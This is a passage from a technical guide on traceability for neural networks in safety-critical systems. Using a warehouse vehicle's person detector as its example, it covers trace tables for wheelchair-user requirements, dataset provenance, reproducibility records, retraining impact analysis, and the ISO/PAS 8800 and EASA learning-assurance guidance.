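The 13 verdicts are correct at the level of documents. The rows link specifications, architecture, design, test specifications and plans, but none ends at source code. A team can link "detect people in wheelchairs" to a validation plan with wheelchair tests regardless of what is inside the network. IEC's separate list of valuable links includes one from code back to detailed design, which has no equivalent in a network. A supplier who cites the annex can therefore claim traceability to the data and the tests, but not to the weights.

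### What replaces design and code

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) starts from the aircraft software standard DO-178C, under which developers refine requirements until a programmer could write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that developers generally can't do this for functions that need a neural network, so the detailed requirements are replaced by whatever the training software needs to produce the network.

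| Ordinary software | Learned model | On the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | Software requirements | Detect people in wheelchairs |
| Detailed requirements and architecture | Labelled training data, network architecture, training settings | Images with marked distances; number and type of layers; loss function |
| Source code | Code that runs the network, and the weights | A short program and a large file of numbers |
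| Tests of the whole software | Validation and test data | Images kept out of training |
| Tests against detailed requirements | None | – |

Nobody can expect a neural network to pass every test, so the trace has to end with a measured result and a limit instead of "passed".

A requirement such as "detect people indoors" applies to every image in the dataset, so linking each image to it doesn't explain why any particular image is included. Aravantinos and Diehl add a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts so that each image can be justified by the part it covers. The vehicle's 216 combinations of light, posture, clothing, distance and visibility could serve as this model. A part is probably too broad if thousands of images link to it, and may be too narrow if hardly any do. Aravantinos and Diehl leave the thresholds to each project.

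They considered tracing the weights by having the training software record which images influenced each one most, but rejected this because a reviewer could not interpret the result. They propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead, by linking each version of the network to the previous version and to the scores of both. An entry for the vehicle might read: "Version 7 doubles the image resolution of version 6. Misses fell from 52 to 40 in 10,000 encounters."

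Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that a developer can get around this record by handing over only the final version and claiming that it worked first time. The computer safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and they printed the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that the domain model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. A link to ordinary code gives no such confidence either, but a reviewer can read the linked function, whereas confidence in a network has to come from the measured results.

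### A trace table for people in wheelchairs

The detector's definition of a person includes anyone sitting. Suppose the team turns the part about wheelchairs into three requirements and allows the network to miss at most 1% of the encounters each one covers. The numbers are illustrative.

| Requirement | Training data | Label rule | Test subset | Misses, version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-1: manual wheelchair, from the front or side | 2,400 images, 60 people | L-4: measure distance to the nearest part of person or chair | 500 encounters, 100 other people | 1 |
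| W-2: manual wheelchair, from behind | 150 images, 5 people | L-4 | 100 encounters, 25 other people | **6** |
| W-3: powered wheelchair | 800 images, 20 people | L-4 | **none** | **none** |
| **none** | 5,000 images of wheelchair users outdoors in snow | L-4 | none | none |

One miss in 500 encounters supports the 1% limit for W-1 with 95% confidence, if the encounters are independent. For W-2, the network missed 6%, and the links lead to only 150 training images of five people. This small set of images is a likely cause, but the team can confirm it only by adding images, retraining and testing again. W-3 has training data but no test, so nobody knows whether the network meets it.

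The snow images came with a dataset that the team bought, and no requirement justifies them because the vehicle works indoors. They outnumber the 3,350 indoor images of wheelchair users, so the network could learn to treat snow as a sign of a wheelchair. As with the unrequested function auto_reset(), the team can find them only by working backward and asking what justifies each group of images.

The table has no column for weights because every row would contain the same entry, "all of them".

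#### Rules that are easy to check

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) works through dataset requirements for a car's vision system. One requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled fails. A script can check this in seconds, but a dataset with no images of wheelchairs would still pass.

Another of their rules allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden in an image. The vehicle's detector has to find anyone with at least a quarter of the body visible, so up to 75% can be hidden. If the vehicle's team copied the 70% rule, its data would leave out people who are between 70% and 75% hidden, even though the detector has to find them. A trace link connects the two rules, but someone still has to compare the numbers to notice the gap.

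#### The history of each image

Each image needs a record of where and when it was taken, the camera and its calibration, a code for the person shown, the version of the labelling policy, the people who labelled it, and any later processing. If the team learns that one camera was out of adjustment in March, making the distances marked on its images 10 cm too long, it can use these records to find the affected images and every version of the network trained on them. The personal codes let a script check that nobody appears in both the training and test data. If the team blurs faces for privacy, it should record that too, because a network might learn to detect people by the blur.

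Well-documented data can still be unsuitable. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed four real-world driving datasets and found that all four had explicit evidence of traceability, but only partial or implicit evidence of label accuracy and of how well the data represent the intended conditions.

### Linking neurons to features

Existing standards require links between the specification and the code. To replace this missing link in neural networks, Cheng and colleagues propose linking neurons to features, meaning the conditions under which each neuron becomes active. In their motorway study, they could do this only partially with techniques such as deconvolution, which projects a neuron's activity back onto the image to show the pattern that caused it.

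To see what such a link would have to establish, suppose one neuron in the person detector activates for 90% of wheelchair users and 1% of other people. In a test set with equal numbers of each group, the neuron appears to detect wheelchairs. But if one person in 500 at the warehouse uses a wheelchair, only about 15% of its activations there come from wheelchair users. The rest might come from people pushing hand trucks, which also have wheels.

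The team also needs to know whether the network depends on that neuron. It can set the neuron's output to zero and repeat the wheelchair tests. If detection falls only from 99% to 98%, the network relies mostly on other neurons, and the link covers only a small part of how it meets the requirement. If detection of crouching people falls as well, the neuron helps meet more than one requirement. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers often look for features in combinations of neurons.

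Recent safety work makes modest claims for these techniques. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists explainability among its test methods for AI, as a way to make a model's decisions "semi-transparent" and find possible weaknesses or biases. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues distrust approximate explanations, but these can still suggest new tests. If an explanation tool highlights the wheels whenever the network detects a wheelchair user, testers should try the network on a photograph of a wheelchair user whose wheels are hidden behind a pallet. Approximate explanations are not enough for backward traceability, which would require an account of every neuron that can affect the stop function.

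### Recording enough to reproduce a model

Aravantinos and Diehl define the training settings as the minimum information that, together with the training data and the architecture, determines the trained network uniquely. For the vehicle, the full record would include:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Version of the images and labels, and how the team divided them | People easily lose track of which version trained which network |
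| Processing of the images before and during training | Cropping or brightening changes what the network learns |
| Architecture, loss function and other settings | These determine how training changes the weights |
| Random seeds | They set the starting weights and the order of the images |
| Versions of the software and hardware | Different versions can round numbers differently |
| Rule for choosing the final version | A training run usually saves many versions |
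| Conversion for the vehicle's processor | The converted network can give different results |
| Checksum of the weights file | It identifies the weights that the team tested |

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and millions of tiny differences can lead to different weights even if every setting is the same.

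The team should therefore store the weights as it would store source code, rather than rely on retraining to reproduce them. If retraining produces weights with a different checksum, the result is a new network that needs its own tests, however similar its scores are. The team still needs the other records to explain a weakness or to change one thing at a time.

### Working a retraining through impact analysis

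To correct the weakness in W-2, the team adds 2,000 images of wheelchair users seen from behind, retrains the networks for both cameras, and changes nothing else. Only one cell in the trace table is different, but retraining may change any weight. Abbaspour and colleagues cite the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that even adapting an existing model to a specific task makes earlier proofs and validations of it obsolete.

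| Item | Effect of the retraining | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| New images | They may contain wrong labels or people from the test data | Checks both |
| Other images, labels and settings | None intended | Compares checksums with the previous run |
| Detection and distance tests | Any result may change | Reruns all of them, for every posture and light level |
| Proofs for the 1,000 reference images | No longer valid | Repeats them |
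| Proof for the small network that combines the two distances | None, as its weights are the same | Keeps it |
| Failure-free hours in service | They belong to the old network | Starts a new count and replays recordings |
| Monitor that checks the network's confidence | Its threshold suited the old network | Sets and tests a new threshold |
| next_state() and the inference engine | None | Keeps the module tests and coverage results |
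| Complete vehicle | It may brake at different moments | Repeats the integration tests and stopping trials |

With ordinary code, the team could follow traceability links to choose which tests to rerun. After retraining networks, it can skip tests only for the parts outside them, so a clear boundary around the networks saves a lot of work.

The total score can hide a new weakness. Suppose version 7 missed 40 of 10,000 test encounters and version 8 misses 32. The new version may detect 20 people whom the old one missed and miss 12 whom the old one detected. If nine of those 12 are crouching, the retraining has made the vehicle more dangerous for people working at the bottom shelf. In Aravantinos and Diehl's record of decisions, a single metric is the evidence that each version is better than the last. The team should therefore add a limit for each requirement and compare the two versions case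 by case.

The W-2 test also needs new encounters. Those 100 encounters are no longer independent evidence, because the team chose the additional training images in response to them. If the network misses nobody in 300 new encounters, that supports the 1% limit.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends planning for such changes during development, with a "model change protocol" that specifies what to do after each foreseeable trigger, such as a planned update, an anomaly in service or an outdated requirement. An entry for the vehicle could read, "If the network misses a person in service, we add similar cases to the training data, rerun every detection test, and release the new version only if the results are within the limits for every requirement." Writing the limits down in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result after an expensive training run.

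The team could also leave the original networks unchanged and train a separate one for wheelchairs. If the vehicle stops whenever any of the networks detects somebody, the new network cannot cancel a detection by the original ones. W-1 to W-3 would then link to one identifiable component. The team would still have to test for false stops and check that the processor can run the additional network in time.

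### Road vehicles and aviation

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, has provided guidance on these links for road vehicles since December 2024. It adapts the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, to AI. It defines a lifecycle for datasets, with separate stages for requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Reviewers check that each dataset requirement links to a requirement on the AI system and to the dataset's design. A later clause covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. ISO considers AI applications too varied for detailed requirements on the product or process, so each project has to justify how much data is enough.

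Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to a neural network that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the worst result is gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its model, while ISO 26262 covers the rest of the car and any conventional processing of the inputs. A simple monitor uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates.

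To build the traces, they go through ISO 26262's list of sensor failures, such as a constant error or a signal stuck at a plausible value. They assign the measures against these failures to the monitor or the network and choose tests for each. An assessor can follow a failure from the list to a component and a test, but the links lead only to the network as a whole, not to its parts. The warehouse team could use the same method, assigning "frozen camera image" to ordinary code and "distance too long" to the network.

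A trace table built only from requirements with an integrity level can also leave out a learned system whose errors could cause severe injury. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when a perception system judges the road suitable. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 assigned no integrity level to unintended activation, because the driver remains responsible. A second analysis, of hazards that arise without any malfunction, still found a risk of severe injury if the system misjudged the road.

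The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its guidance on developing learned models "learning assurance". EASA (2026) acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe a model's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and that this behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. It expects evidence for a declared operational domain, controls on how developers select and label data, configuration control, and a clear link to the aircraft safety assessment.

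| | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safety requirements that the vehicle's designers allocate to the AI system | Intended function and operational domain |
| Link to data | Dataset requirements with their own lifecycle | Evidence on selection, labelling, quality and representativeness |
| Status in December 2026 | Published in December 2024 | Issue 02 published in March 2024; Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 |

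Comments on the proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August. EASA says the new issue extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to operations where the human user may be remote or absent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the operational domain into evidence about the model. The paper identifies traceability from that domain to the individual networks as a key remaining challenge.

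More detail should come from ED-324, an industry standard for aircraft systems with machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), who are writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December. EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, date from November 2025.

Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor EASA's guidance applies to a warehouse vehicle. While TS 22440 is unpublished, the team could use the dataset stages from ISO/PAS 8800 and ask its assessor to accept them as part of the additional requirements for a Class II model.
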